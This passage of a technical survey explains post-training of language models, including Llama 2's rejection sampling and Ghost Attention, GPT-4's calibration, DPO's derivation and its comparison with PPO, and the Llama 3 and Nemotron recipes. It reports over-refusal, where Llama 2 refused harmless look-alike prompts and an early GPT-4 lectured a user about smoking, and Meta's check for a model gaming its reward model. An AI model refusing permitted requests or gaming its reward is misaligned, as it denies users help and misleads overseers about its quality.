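#### How version 3 got worse at rhyming

Up to version 3, Meta fine-tuned each version of Llama 2's chat model only on the best answers from the version before. The reward scores kept improving, but when the researchers read the outputs, they noticed that version 3 was worse than earlier versions at writing poems that rhymed.

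Touvron and colleagues treat this as a case of forgetting and leave the cause for later research. The way they chose the data may explain it. Each version started again from the base model, so it could learn only from its own training answers. If version 2's top-scoring poems rhymed less well than version 1's, version 3 would not have been trained on the better ones.

From then on, Meta added the top answers from all earlier versions to the training data. The paper says this fixed the problem and brought considerable improvements, but gives no figures.

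#### Adding PPO

After version 4, Meta ran PPO on the model that rejection sampling had produced, then sampled again from the resulting model. The KL coefficient was 0.005 for the larger models, a quarter of InstructGPT's. Training took 200 to 400 iterations of 512 answers each. Each iteration took about five and a half minutes for the largest model, so its training took about 18 to 37 hours.

Later model families, including Llama 3, Qwen2 and Apple Intelligence, also used rejection sampling, according to *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024). *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) still describes it as a popular choice alongside PPO.

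### Keeping to instructions and refusing too much

Early RLHF versions of Llama 2 tended to stop following standing instructions, such as to act as Napoleon, after a few exchanges. Meta's solution, Ghost Attention, borrows from Anthropic's context distillation. Meta added the instruction to every user message in a conversation and had the latest model write the replies. It then deleted the instruction from all messages but the first and fine-tuned the model to give the same final reply. Afterwards the model followed such instructions for more than 20 turns. It could also keep answering in haiku, an instruction that was not used in training.

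Meta used context distillation for safety too. It put a line such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before hostile prompts, collected the answers, and trained the model to give them without the line. This could make an already good answer vaguer, with generic warnings in place of a relevant reply. Meta therefore kept the new answer only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the old one.

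The researchers tested whether safety training made the model less helpful by holding the helpfulness data at about 900,000 examples and adding up to 100,000 safety examples in stages. Safety scores rose sharply while the average helpfulness score stayed the same. Both scores came from Meta's own reward models, which may not detect every kind of damage.

A separate count found that the safety data led the model to refuse some harmless requests. When trained on all the safety data, it wrongly refused only about 0.05 per cent of the prompts in the helpfulness test. It did so much more often on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had designed to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet.

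### The comparison with ChatGPT

Meta had people compare Llama 2-Chat with other assistants on about 4,000 prompts, with three raters for each. The 70-billion-parameter model won 36 per cent of its comparisons with the March 2023 version of ChatGPT, tied 31.5 per cent and lost the remaining 32.5 per cent.

Llama 2-Chat and ChatGPT were about level, and the raters often disagreed. Their agreement scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement, with close contests such as this one towards the lower end. The prompts also included no coding or reasoning. On HumanEval, a test of writing Python code, the largest Llama 2 base model scored 29.9 and GPT-3.5 scored 48.1, so a comparison that included programming would probably have favoured ChatGPT. The result is good evidence that an outside team could match OpenAI's assistant in ordinary conversation, but not that it could do so in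 other uses, such as coding and reasoning.

Llama 2-Chat did better with automatic judges than with human raters. Its final version beat ChatGPT more than 60 per cent of the time when GPT-4 was the judge, on a different set of prompts, and more often still when Meta's own reward models were. Meta used its reward models to choose between candidate versions because they were cheap, then confirmed the major versions with human raters. It also kept a second reward model, trained on public comparisons, to detect whether the assistant was merely learning to score well on the first. Meta had seen no sign of this by publication.

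### Meta's case for judgements over demonstrations

Many of the Llama 2 researchers initially preferred SFT. A demonstration gives the model a training signal at every token, whereas reinforcement learning had a reputation for instability and seemed "a somewhat shadowy field" to language researchers. By the end of the project, they considered reinforcement learning highly effective, particularly relative to the money and time it required.

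The Llama 2 paper first argues that RLHF helps correct for bad demonstrations. Even skilled annotators vary a lot in how well they write, and SFT teaches the model to reproduce the whole range, including the careless answers. People are more consistent when they compare two answers, so a reward model soon learns to give the careless ones low scores. The lowest-scoring answers gradually disappeared across Meta's successive versions of Llama 2-Chat.

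They also argue that SFT limits a model to the level of its best annotators, while RLHF does not. During RLHF, the model may write something no annotator would have thought of, and an annotator can still recognise that it is better, much as people who cannot paint can judge paintings. Touvron and colleagues suggest that RLHF is the fundamental reason language models write better than people on some tasks, and that supervised data may no longer be the gold standard.

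The first argument is consistent with the mathematics of the two losses, but the evidence from Llama 2 is too weak to fully support the conclusion. The improved scores came from the reward models that Meta was training against. The reward models' accuracy of 55 per cent on the closest pairs suggests that the comparisons were also noisy. And Meta never tested spending the money for its 1.4 million comparisons on better demonstrations instead.

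Llama 2 is also better evidence for training on people's judgements than for reinforcement learning with PPO. By Meta's own account, SFT alone had already made the model's answers roughly as good as its annotators'. Meta then trained the next four versions with the same loss, on answers that the model had written and a reward model had selected.

A small experiment in the Llama 2 paper adds detail to Kirk and colleagues' finding that RLHF reduces variety. Meta sampled 25 answers to each of ten creative and ten factual prompts at a range of temperatures. On factual prompts, such as a question about a capital city, later versions increasingly gave the same answer even at high temperatures. On creative prompts, such as a request for a poem, raising the temperature still produced nearly as much variety as in the SFT model. Twenty prompts are too few for a firm result, but the experiment suggests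 that users would not miss some of the variety that RLHF removes.

### GPT-4's exam scores and calibration

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before Llama 2. The company said little about how it trained the model, but published two comparisons between the base model and the finished one.

The first comparison used the multiple-choice questions from a set of professional and academic exams. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the base model averaged 73.7 per cent and the RLHF model 74.0 per cent. OpenAI concluded that the model's ability at exams came mainly from pretraining. The result also shows no alignment tax on this kind of test. But answering multiple-choice questions uses little of what post-training teaches, and OpenAI published no such comparison for written answers.

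On TruthfulQA, the set of questions that invite misconceptions, the GPT-4 base model scored only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but its score rose considerably after RLHF. OpenAI describes this post-training process as the same one it had used for GPT-3.5. The company had not checked whether its RLHF data contained any of the test questions.

The second comparison was of *calibration*, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives a probability of 70 per cent to each of a hundred answers, about 70 of them will be right. OpenAI took questions from the exam benchmark MMLU, grouped the model's answers by the probability it gave them, and checked how many in each group were correct. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, called the *expected calibration error*, rose from 0.007 (0.7 percentage points) for the base model to 0.074 (7.4 points) after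 post-training.

A model can become less calibrated without becoming less accurate. Suppose the base model gives option B a probability of 70 per cent on a hundred similar questions and is right on 70 of them. If post-training raises that probability to 95 per cent, the model still chooses B and gets 70 right, but its confidence is now 25 points too high. RLHF could plausibly cause this because, unlike pretraining, it does not reward probabilities that match real frequencies. OpenAI did not establish which part of post-training made GPT-4 less calibrated.

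For safety, OpenAI supplemented human comparisons with *rule-based reward models*. Its instructions to annotators had sometimes been too vague, and the resulting models could help with crimes or refuse harmless requests. An early GPT-4, asked where to find cheap cigarettes, lectured the user about smoking before answering. To correct this, OpenAI gave GPT-4 a written rubric and had it classify each answer as a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in a poor style, a safe answer or disallowed content. The model being trained then received extra reward for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The method resembles DeepMind's rule model for Sparrow, but GPT-4 could apply a rubric without being trained on examples of it. With this method and OpenAI's other safety measures, GPT-4 complied with disallowed requests 82 per cent less often than GPT-3.5.

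### What the companies kept private

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, dataset construction and training method, citing competition and safety. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* lists a reward model lead, a "data flywheel lead" and a human data operations manager among its contributors, so the company had a sizeable operation for collecting feedback. The report doesn't give the number of annotators, demonstrations or comparisons.

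Anthropic named its training methods but gave few details. *Model Card Claude 3* says that the Claude 3 models, "like its predecessors", which include Claude 2, were trained with methods including unsupervised learning and Constitutional AI. Anthropic updated Claude 2 in late 2023, and the *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix* says that the new version did not have a new base model. The appendix reports new results on honesty, but outsiders could not tell what further training had produced them.

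Google's December 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models says they were instruction-tuned with SFT and RLHF, using a reward model. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) gives a rough measure of how much Google disclosed about PaLM 2, its main model earlier that year. The index scored ten developers on a hundred indicators, some of them about *data labour*, the people who produce and label training data. On these, PaLM 2 scored zero, GPT-4 14 per cent, and Claude 2 and Llama 2 29 per cent each.

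Llama 2 scored low despite its detailed paper because Meta documented its method more fully than its workforce. Anyone can download Llama 2 and Llama 2-Chat and compare them, as Lin and colleagues did, but outsiders cannot retrain the reward models because Meta did not release its preference comparisons. Outsiders cannot compare the base and finished versions of GPT-4, Claude 2 or PaLM 2, because they cannot download either version.

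Disclosure improved the following year, when the average score on the index rose from 37 to 58 (*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). However, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) still listed data labour among the subjects on which most or all developers disclosed little.

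## Preference tuning without reinforcement learning, 2023 to 2024

Meta had the staff and computers to run PPO on a 70-billion-parameter model, but most academic groups and small companies did not. In May 2023, two months before Llama 2 came out, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) at Stanford published an alternative in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Their method, DPO, trains a model on preference comparisons with a loss almost as simple as SFT's. In his lecture slides *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Lambert (2026) describes 2024 as the year when DPO dominated open models.

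### What PPO requires

PPO keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used PPO to train a 13-billion-parameter policy. The other three models were usually the same size, which makes 52 billion parameters in all. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model.

PPO also has to generate new answers throughout training, one token at a time, and this took more than 95 per cent of the training time. On about 61,000 comparisons, PPO took three days and training the reward model took about ten hours, while DPO took nine hours. Generating answers in batches eight times as large made PPO five times faster but slightly lowered the final scores, because the policy then learned from answers that an older version of itself had written.

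PPO is also sensitive to its settings, and poor ones can leave a model worse than SFT alone. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, trained Code Llama 34B, a Meta model for programming, on APPS, a set of coding problems. After SFT, the model solved 38.6 per cent of the introductory problems within five attempts. PPO with a batch size of 64 cut that to 18.0 per cent. Rescaling the advantages within each batch brought it back to 38.1, larger batches raised it to 42.3, and slowly updating the reference model towards the policy raised it to 44.4.

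### Deriving the DPO loss

For a given reward $r$, the policy that does best under RLHF's objective is the one derived earlier:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Rafailov and colleagues used this formula in the opposite direction, to find the reward for which a given policy is the best one. Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for $r$ gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

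The last term is a problem, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, and there are far too many to add up. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both and cancels. Write $\Delta^*(y)$ for the log of an answer's probability under $\pi^*$ minus the log of its probability under the reference model. Then

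$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta\,\Delta^*(y_w) - \beta\,\Delta^*(y_l).$$

The last step is to put this difference into InstructGPT's reward-model loss, and to replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with $\pi$, the policy being trained, which turns $\Delta^*$ into $\Delta$:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y_w) - \beta\,\Delta(y_l)\big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

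This is still a loss for training a reward model, but an answer's score is now $\beta$ times the change in its log probability since training began. Rafailov and colleagues call this score the *implicit reward*. Fitting it to the comparisons also produces the optimal policy for it, so no reinforcement learning is needed. They prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward equals some policy's implicit reward plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. This constant affects neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy.

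### The loss for one pair of answers

This example uses the same two answers about the blue sky, with β set to 0.1. The reference model assigns a log probability of −40 to the Rayleigh answer and −30 to the vague one.

| Answer | Reference model | Policy after some training | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rayleigh scattering (preferred) | −40 | −35 | +5 | 0.5 |
| "Stuff" | −30 | −35 | −5 | −0.5 |

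At the start, the policy is identical to the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. After the changes in the table, the implicit rewards differ by 1.0, so the predicted chance that an annotator prefers the Rayleigh answer is $\sigma(1.0)$, or 73 per cent, and the loss falls to 0.31.

Each update raises the log probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The update's strength is proportional to the probability that the implicit reward gives to the wrong choice. Here that probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.27, so updates are now about half as strong. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate.

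### First results

The original DPO experiments used models with up to 6 billion parameters. On the Reddit posts from Stiennon and colleagues' study, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for PPO's. People comparing the two directly chose DPO's summary 58 per cent of the time. When both models summarised news articles without further training, DPO won 36 per cent of comparisons with the reference summaries, while PPO won 26 per cent.

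On a simpler task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, DPO earned more reward than PPO at any given KL divergence from the reference model, even when PPO was trained on the true reward, which came from the classifier that had labelled the data. Since both methods have the same optimum, PPO must have fallen well short of it. On dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues had no working PPO model to compare with, because the public one they tried was no better than its base model. The results show that DPO beat the PPO that a capable academic group could run in 2023, which is not necessarily PPO at its best.

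### Zephyr, Tülu 2 and Mixtral

Zephyr, the model that drew wide attention to DPO, came out in October 2023. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) at the company Hugging Face trained it from Mistral 7B, a base model from the French company Mistral AI, and used no human annotators.

For SFT, the team used UltraChat, which has 1.47 million conversations written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. A model trained on all of them made capitalization mistakes and began answers with "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was how to clean a car, so the team filtered the set down to about 200,000 conversations. For DPO, they used UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from various models and GPT-4's score for each answer. They used the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and a random choice from the other three as the rejected one. Training runs typically took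 two to four hours on 16 GPUs.

The table gives the scores Tunstall and colleagues reported. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 rates a model's answers from 1 to 10. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares the model's answers with those of text-davinci-003.

| Model | Parameters | Preference training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 7 billion | DPO | 7.34 | 90.6% |
| Llama 2-Chat | 70 billion | RLHF | 6.86 | 92.7% |
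| GPT-3.5 Turbo | not public | RLHF | 7.94 | 89.4% |
| GPT-4 | not public | RLHF | 8.99 | 95.3% |

Zephyr roughly matched the largest Llama 2-Chat in chat at a tenth of its size. But GPT-4 judged the comparison and had also chosen the preferred answers used to train Zephyr, which favours Zephyr. On the exam questions of MMLU, which need no judge, Zephyr scored 61.4 and the largest Llama 2-Chat scored 69.8. Zephyr was also much weaker than the commercial models at mathematics and coding, and its creators had not tried to make it safe. DPO still needed SFT first. When the team applied DPO directly to the base model, the resulting model performed terribly.

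Tülu 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, extended DPO to a model with 70 billion parameters. Ivison and colleagues write that the largest version reached state-of-the-art results on AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models. They also list Mixtral-Instruct, the assistant version of a larger Mistral AI model, among the strong models trained with DPO.

Training the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 with DPO on UltraFeedback raised its average score on eleven benchmarks from 56.8 after SFT to 61.0. Truthfulness rose from 56.6 to 69.3 and instruction following from 44.2 to 52.8, while factual knowledge barely changed (55.4 to 55.3).

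### Whether DPO loses anything

By early 2024 many of the best academic results used DPO, while the companies that made ChatGPT and Claude used reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues set out to explain the discrepancy. They proved that any policy PPO could find by optimising a learned reward also minimises the DPO loss, but that the DPO loss is also minimised by some policies PPO would never produce.

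Their example has three possible answers. The reference model gives A and B half the time each and never gives C, and the only comparison in the data says that A is better than B. If the policy gives A with probability $a$ and B with probability $b$, the DPO loss is

$$\log\big(1 + (b/a)^{\beta}\big),$$

which is lowest whenever $b$ is zero. A policy that answers A 10 per cent of the time and C 90 per cent of the time therefore has a perfect loss, although nobody has ever judged C. PPO would never settle on this policy, because the KL penalty for giving C is infinite. The reference model appears in the DPO loss too, but only through the answers in the dataset, so nothing in the loss directly holds the policy in place elsewhere. Real training stops long before such a minimum, so the example shows what the loss permits and not what DPO usually does.

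The same study compared the two methods on real data. With Llama 2 7B and a set of comparisons about safety, PPO made 99.5 per cent of answers safe and DPO 55.4 per cent. Much of the gap came from a mismatch between the model and the comparisons, whose answers other models had written. SFT on the safe answers beforehand raised DPO to 71.8 per cent, and removing pairs whose two answers were both safe or both unsafe raised it to 95.8 per cent. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's answer 42 per cent of the time and the DPO model's 30 per cent, and the rest were ties.

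The most dramatic result was on CodeContests, a set of difficult programming problems. Code Llama 34B solved 15.2 per cent of them after SFT and 22.4 per cent after PPO. After DPO it wrote meaningless fragments of code and solved none. This is weak evidence about RLHF, because PPO's reward came from running the programs on test cases, not from a learned reward model that could make mistakes. The zero score also looks more like the result of a collapsed training run than a measure of what DPO can do.

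#### A comparison on the same data

Ivison and colleagues ran the fairest test of DPO against PPO. They started from the same 13-billion-parameter SFT model each time and trained it with DPO and PPO on the same comparisons from five sources, using at most 60,908 from each. The scores are averages over the eleven benchmarks, on which the SFT model averaged 56.8.

| Source of the comparisons | DPO | PPO |
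|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange votes | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena visitors (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar (AI rankings) | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback (AI scores) | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO did better in all five comparisons, by 0.7 points on average. Its models scored 2.9 points higher on coding, 2.3 higher on safety and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. They were also much more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems without being shown how, which may explain the gain in reasoning.

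The data mattered far more than the algorithm. DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets, including two versions of UltraFeedback. The lowest score came from training on a 2024 set of Chatbot Arena votes, which cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1, apparently because the site's visitors tended to prefer more toxic answers.

Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with one of 70 billion slightly widened PPO's lead over DPO, raising PPO's average from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly through gains in school mathematics. PPO also led with Llama 3 8B as the base model, scoring 65.8 with the larger reward model against DPO's 64.1. But changing only the mixture of prompts for that PPO run lowered the score to 58.9, below the 61.3 of the SFT model it had started from.

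Lambert, who helped to build both Zephyr and Tülu 2, estimates in his 2026 slides that DPO achieves about 80 per cent or more of the final performance. The UltraFeedback figures are close to that if "performance" means improvement over SFT, since DPO gained 4.2 points and PPO 5.4, which puts DPO's gain at 78 per cent of PPO's. That makes DPO a good choice for a group with a few GPUs, though a company whose product depends on being slightly better than its competitors' may reasonably choose PPO.

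### On-policy data and pushing down bad answers

DPO and PPO differ in several ways, so comparing them doesn't reveal which difference matters. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of training on answers the model has just written from the effect of a loss that actively lowers the probability of bad answers. PPO has both features, DPO has only the second, and SFT on the preferred answers has neither. Four of DPO's six inventors worked on the study.

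They built artificial tasks in which the true reward depends only on the length of an answer. In one, shorter was always better, so the reference model would rarely write the best answers. On this task, fresh samples helped PPO considerably, and DPO did much better than SFT on the preferred answers. In another, the best length was the average length in the data, so the reference model was already close to the target, and all the methods did about equally well.

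Combining the two ingredients also helped. To run DPO on-policy, the team had the current model write several answers, ranked them with a reward model, and trained on a better and a worse one. This beat both ordinary DPO and PPO in the tasks where the target was far from what the reference model usually wrote. In separate experiments on real preference datasets, with models of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, the team confirmed that fresh samples helped other methods and that DPO beat SFT trained on the preferred answers. These datasets usually favour longer answers than the reference model writes, so they resemble the harder artificial tasks.

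So PPO's advantage may not come from the reinforcement learning algorithm itself. A later experiment by Swamy and colleagues supports this reading, because fresh samples improved their summaries even though they used the DPO loss throughout.

### When the preferred answer becomes less probable

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the changes in the two answers' log probabilities. In the example about the sky, the preferred answer gained 5 in log probability and the other lost 5. If the preferred answer had lost 5 and the other had lost 15, the gap would still be 10 and the loss would still be 0.31, but the preferred answer would be about 150 times less probable than before training.

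When Tajwar and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO, the log probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers both fell throughout training. The lost probability goes to answers that are not in the data, which may be better or worse.

With Mistral 7B and UltraFeedback, the preferred answers became more probable and the rejected ones less probable, as intended. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model and to the data, in which the two answers often came from models of different ability and had less in common. When two solutions to a mathematics problem are identical until the last line, lowering the probability of the wrong one can easily lower that of the right one too.

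There is also a mathematical reason, from a 2024 paper by Rafailov and others that Tajwar and colleagues discuss. Suppose the reference model already produces answers exactly as often as they occur among the preferred ones. The average change in their log probability is then

$$E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi),$$

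which can never be positive, so any change at all makes the preferred answers less probable on average. Real models meet this condition only roughly. But the original DPO paper recommends doing SFT on the preferred answers first if no suitable SFT model exists, and this brings the reference model closer to it.

One remedy is to build the pairs from fresh samples of the current model each round. An answer that gains probability by accident then soon appears in the data and gets a score. Xu and colleagues did this for four rounds in their safety experiment, and DPO reached 99.9 per cent safe answers, but its answers were still much less helpful than PPO's. This on-policy version of DPO again needs a reward model and the slow generation of answers, though still no value function.

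A cheaper remedy is to add the SFT loss on the preferred answer:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda\log\pi(y_w\mid x).$$

With λ at 0.01, the total loss is 0.66 if the Rayleigh answer rises to −35 and 0.76 if it sinks to −45, so training now favours the first outcome. Meta added a term of this kind in Llama 3. SFT alone would not be enough, because in experiments by Tajwar and colleagues it also raised the probability of the rejected answers.

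### IPO and KTO

Researchers soon proposed many variants of DPO, and two of the best known each drop one of its assumptions.

*Identity preference optimisation* (IPO, 2023) drops the Bradley–Terry assumption that preferences come from a difference in scores. Under that assumption, an answer that annotators always prefer must have an infinitely higher score, so widening the gap always lowers DPO's loss. In the example, the loss falls from 0.31 at a gap of 10 in log probability to 0.007 at a gap of 50, but it never reaches zero. IPO instead penalises the squared distance between the gap and a fixed target. If the target were 5, a gap of 10 would be too wide and training would narrow it. This makes a model trained with IPO less likely to drift far from the reference model when the data contain only one judgement per pair.

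*Kahneman–Tversky optimisation* (KTO, 2024), named after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses, uses single answers marked as good or bad and doesn't need pairs. The marks can come from users clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and companies can collect these much more easily than comparisons.

Ivison and colleagues noted in 2024 that comparisons of these methods had so far found that they performed about equally well. In one of Tajwar and colleagues' toy problems, IPO improved with fresh samples, as DPO did.

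### When the choice matters

The proof that DPO and RLHF share an optimum assumes that the policy can represent the best answer to every prompt and that the comparisons cover the answers the policy might give. Recent theory has concentrated on what happens when such assumptions fail. Examples include *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) and *Why DPO is a misspecified estimator and how to fix it* (2026).

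In the experiments, ordinary DPO is usually good enough for adjusting tone, format or helpfulness in a model that already gives good answers fairly often, provided the comparisons contain answers like its own. Fresh samples are worthwhile when the model seldom writes the best answers. Swamy and colleagues' results suggest that, for fresh samples to help, judging an answer must also be easier than writing it.

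The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* makes a similar distinction. It describes ordinary DPO and its relatives mainly as ways to improve behaviour a model can already produce, and online versions as a way to make the compared responses closer to what the model itself writes.

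## The post-training recipes published in 2024

DPO made preference training affordable for small groups, and developers with far more resources were also changing their methods. In 2024, several companies that let anyone download their models also described how they had trained them. Most kept InstructGPT's order of SFT followed by preference training, but language models now wrote most of the answers that annotators had once written.

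The main accounts, all published in 2024, are Nvidia's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*, Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2*, Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues) from the Allen Institute for AI. Apple also published a report on the models behind Apple Intelligence, which Lambert summarised in his newsletter, Interconnects.

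| Model | SFT data | Source of the judgements | Training after SFT | Rounds | Averaging of models | Use of checkable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B | 1 million examples, nearly all model-written | Mostly a reward model trained on 10,000 human-labelled examples | DPO, then a variant called RPO | 4 | None described | Choosing the better answer in a pair |
| Llama 3 | Mostly model-written | Annotators | DPO | 6 | Yes | Filtering SFT data |
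| Apple's models | Written by people and models | Annotators | Online reinforcement learning | Several | None described | Filtering answers in mathematics and code |
| Gemma 2 | Mostly written by a larger model | A reward model trained on labelled comparisons | Online reinforcement learning | 1 | Yes | None described |
| Tülu 3 | 939,000 prompts, with answers mostly from models | GPT-4o | DPO, then RLVR | 1 | Tried but not used | Reward |
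| Qwen2.5 | Millions of examples | A reward model, in the online stage | Offline, then online reinforcement learning | 1, in two stages | Used in Qwen2 | Validating data for the offline stage |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.5 million examples from DeepSeek's own models | A reward model | Online reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 1 | None described | Part of the reward |

In *online* reinforcement learning, the policy keeps generating new answers during training. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) is a version of PPO without the value function. It samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

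### One round of Llama 3

Meta trained the assistant versions of Llama 3, the largest of which has 405 billion parameters, in six rounds. Each round began with annotators talking to the latest models. At every turn they saw answers from two different models. Meta used several models at once, each trained on a different mixture of data, so one might be stronger at code than another. As with Llama 2, annotators chose the better answer and recorded how much better it was. Sometimes they then improved the chosen answer by editing it or telling the model what to change, which gave Meta three answers ranked by quality. As the models got better, Meta moved to more complex prompts that targeted their remaining weaknesses.

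Meta then trained a new reward model on the comparisons from all the rounds so far. It used only pairs in which annotators had called the chosen answer "significantly better" or "better". Llama 2's reward models had done only modestly better than guessing on closer pairs. Meta also dropped the margin it had added to the loss for Llama 2, because the benefit shrank as the data grew.

The next step was rejection sampling. For each of the annotators' prompts, the best available model generated between 10 and 30 answers, and the reward model picked one. If a model produces an excellent answer to a prompt one time in ten, 20 samples have an 88 per cent chance of including at least one. In later rounds, Meta also gave the model extra instructions about tone and format for these answers.

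Meta fine-tuned the base model on the selected answers, other model-written data for particular skills, and a small amount of data from people. General requests in English made up a little over half the examples, reasoning and tool use about a fifth, and code about 15 per cent. Each round of SFT started again from the base model, so improvements passed from one round to the next through the data.

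Meta then trained the model with DPO, mainly on the newest comparisons. The answers in these comparisons came from the best models of the previous round, so they resembled what the SFT model would write. Meta changed the DPO loss in two ways. First, it left out formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends an answer. These tokens appear in both the preferred and the rejected answer, so DPO pushes their probability up and down at the same time, and models trained with them in the loss sometimes repeated their endings or stopped abruptly. Second, Meta added the SFT loss on the preferred answer, with a weight of 0.2, to keep that answer from becoming less probable.

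At each stage Meta averaged the parameters of several models that it had trained with different data or settings. If a parameter is 0.30 in one model and 0.34 in another, it is 0.32 in the average. The result is a single model of the same size, so it takes no more compute to run. Meta then gave the new models to the annotators and began the next round.

Averaging the weights of several models is common in these recipes, but there is little evidence that it helps. Lambert and colleagues tested it on Tülu 3's SFT models. At 8 billion parameters, their best average of two models scored 60.2 on their benchmarks, compared with 60.1 for the best single model. At 70 billion, the average scored 72.5 and the single model 72.6. Their models differed only in the random seed, while Meta's differed in data and settings, so averaging may have helped Meta more.

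### How the reward model became a filter

InstructGPT used the reward model's scores as the reward for PPO. Llama 2 used them both for PPO and for choosing SFT data. Lambert and Timbers write that Llama 3's reward model "only filters". It picked the best of the sampled answers and helped remove poor examples from the rest of the SFT data. Llama 3's DPO stage used the annotators' choices directly.

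Although this looks like a retreat from reinforcement learning, selection has a similar effect. Suppose an answer $y$ scores higher than a share $u$ of the answers that the model $\pi$ would give to a prompt. If a program draws $n$ answers and keeps the best, it keeps $y$ only when $y$ is among them and the other $n-1$ all score lower. When any single answer is improbable, the new probability of $y$ is therefore approximately

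$$\pi_n(y\mid x) = n\,u^{\,n-1}\,\pi(y\mid x).$$

Choosing the best of 20 samples makes an answer that beats 95 per cent of the others about 7.5 times as probable, while the probability of one in the middle falls almost to zero. The RLHF optimum also multiplies each answer's probability by a number that rises with its score, $e^{r/\beta}$. SFT on selected answers therefore trains the model towards the same kind of target as RLHF, but with a loss that contains no reward.

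The two targets differ because selection depends only on the order of the scores and can make an answer at most $n$ times as probable in one round. With InstructGPT's small β, the RLHF optimum could multiply the ratio of two answers' probabilities by trillions. Selection's smaller effect per round may be one reason developers who use it run several rounds.

Meta kept the name "supervised finetuning" for this stage "even though many of the training targets are model-generated". Human preferences had already shaped the SFT data, so comparing Llama 3 before and after DPO is not enough to measure what preference training added.

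### Checking model-written data

Training on model-written data can pass on the model's flaws. In early rounds of post-training, Llama 3 produced too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies, and Meta wrote rules to remove or rebalance them. Meta also scored each example's quality with the reward model and by having Llama 3 grade it. The two scores often differed, so Meta kept examples that either method rated highly. It then removed near-duplicates, favoring examples that were both good and difficult.

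Meta's work on code shows why selection matters. Its smaller Llama 3 models improved a lot when they trained on a larger model's answers. The 405-billion-parameter model had no larger model to learn from, and training it on its own answers did not help and sometimes made it worse. So Meta checked and ran the model's code. The model wrote a solution and tests for it, and if the solution failed, it used the error messages to revise it. About 20 per cent of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision. Unlike unchecked answers, failed tests give the model information it didn't have when it wrote the solution.

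Running a program is a poor way to check whether an explanation of it is good. To create training examples for documenting and explaining code, Llama 3 wrote documentation or an explanation for existing code, then tried to recreate the code from that text alone. It compared the result with the original, and Meta kept the examples with the best match. In all, Meta used more than 2.7 million model-written coding examples.

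Filters can also be too strict. At one point Meta kept only coding answers that Llama 3 had given full marks for correctness and style. Benchmark scores fell, mainly because the filter had thrown out many of the hardest prompts. Meta recovered the loss by revising answers to some of those prompts until they passed.

#### Nemotron's 20,000 human examples

Nvidia used even less human data for Nemotron. People provided about 20,000 examples, half for SFT and half for the reward model and preference training. Models generated the rest, more than 98 per cent of the data. Mistral AI's Mixtral-Instruct generated the first batch. An unfinished version of Nemotron trained on that batch outperformed Mixtral-Instruct and then generated the next one.

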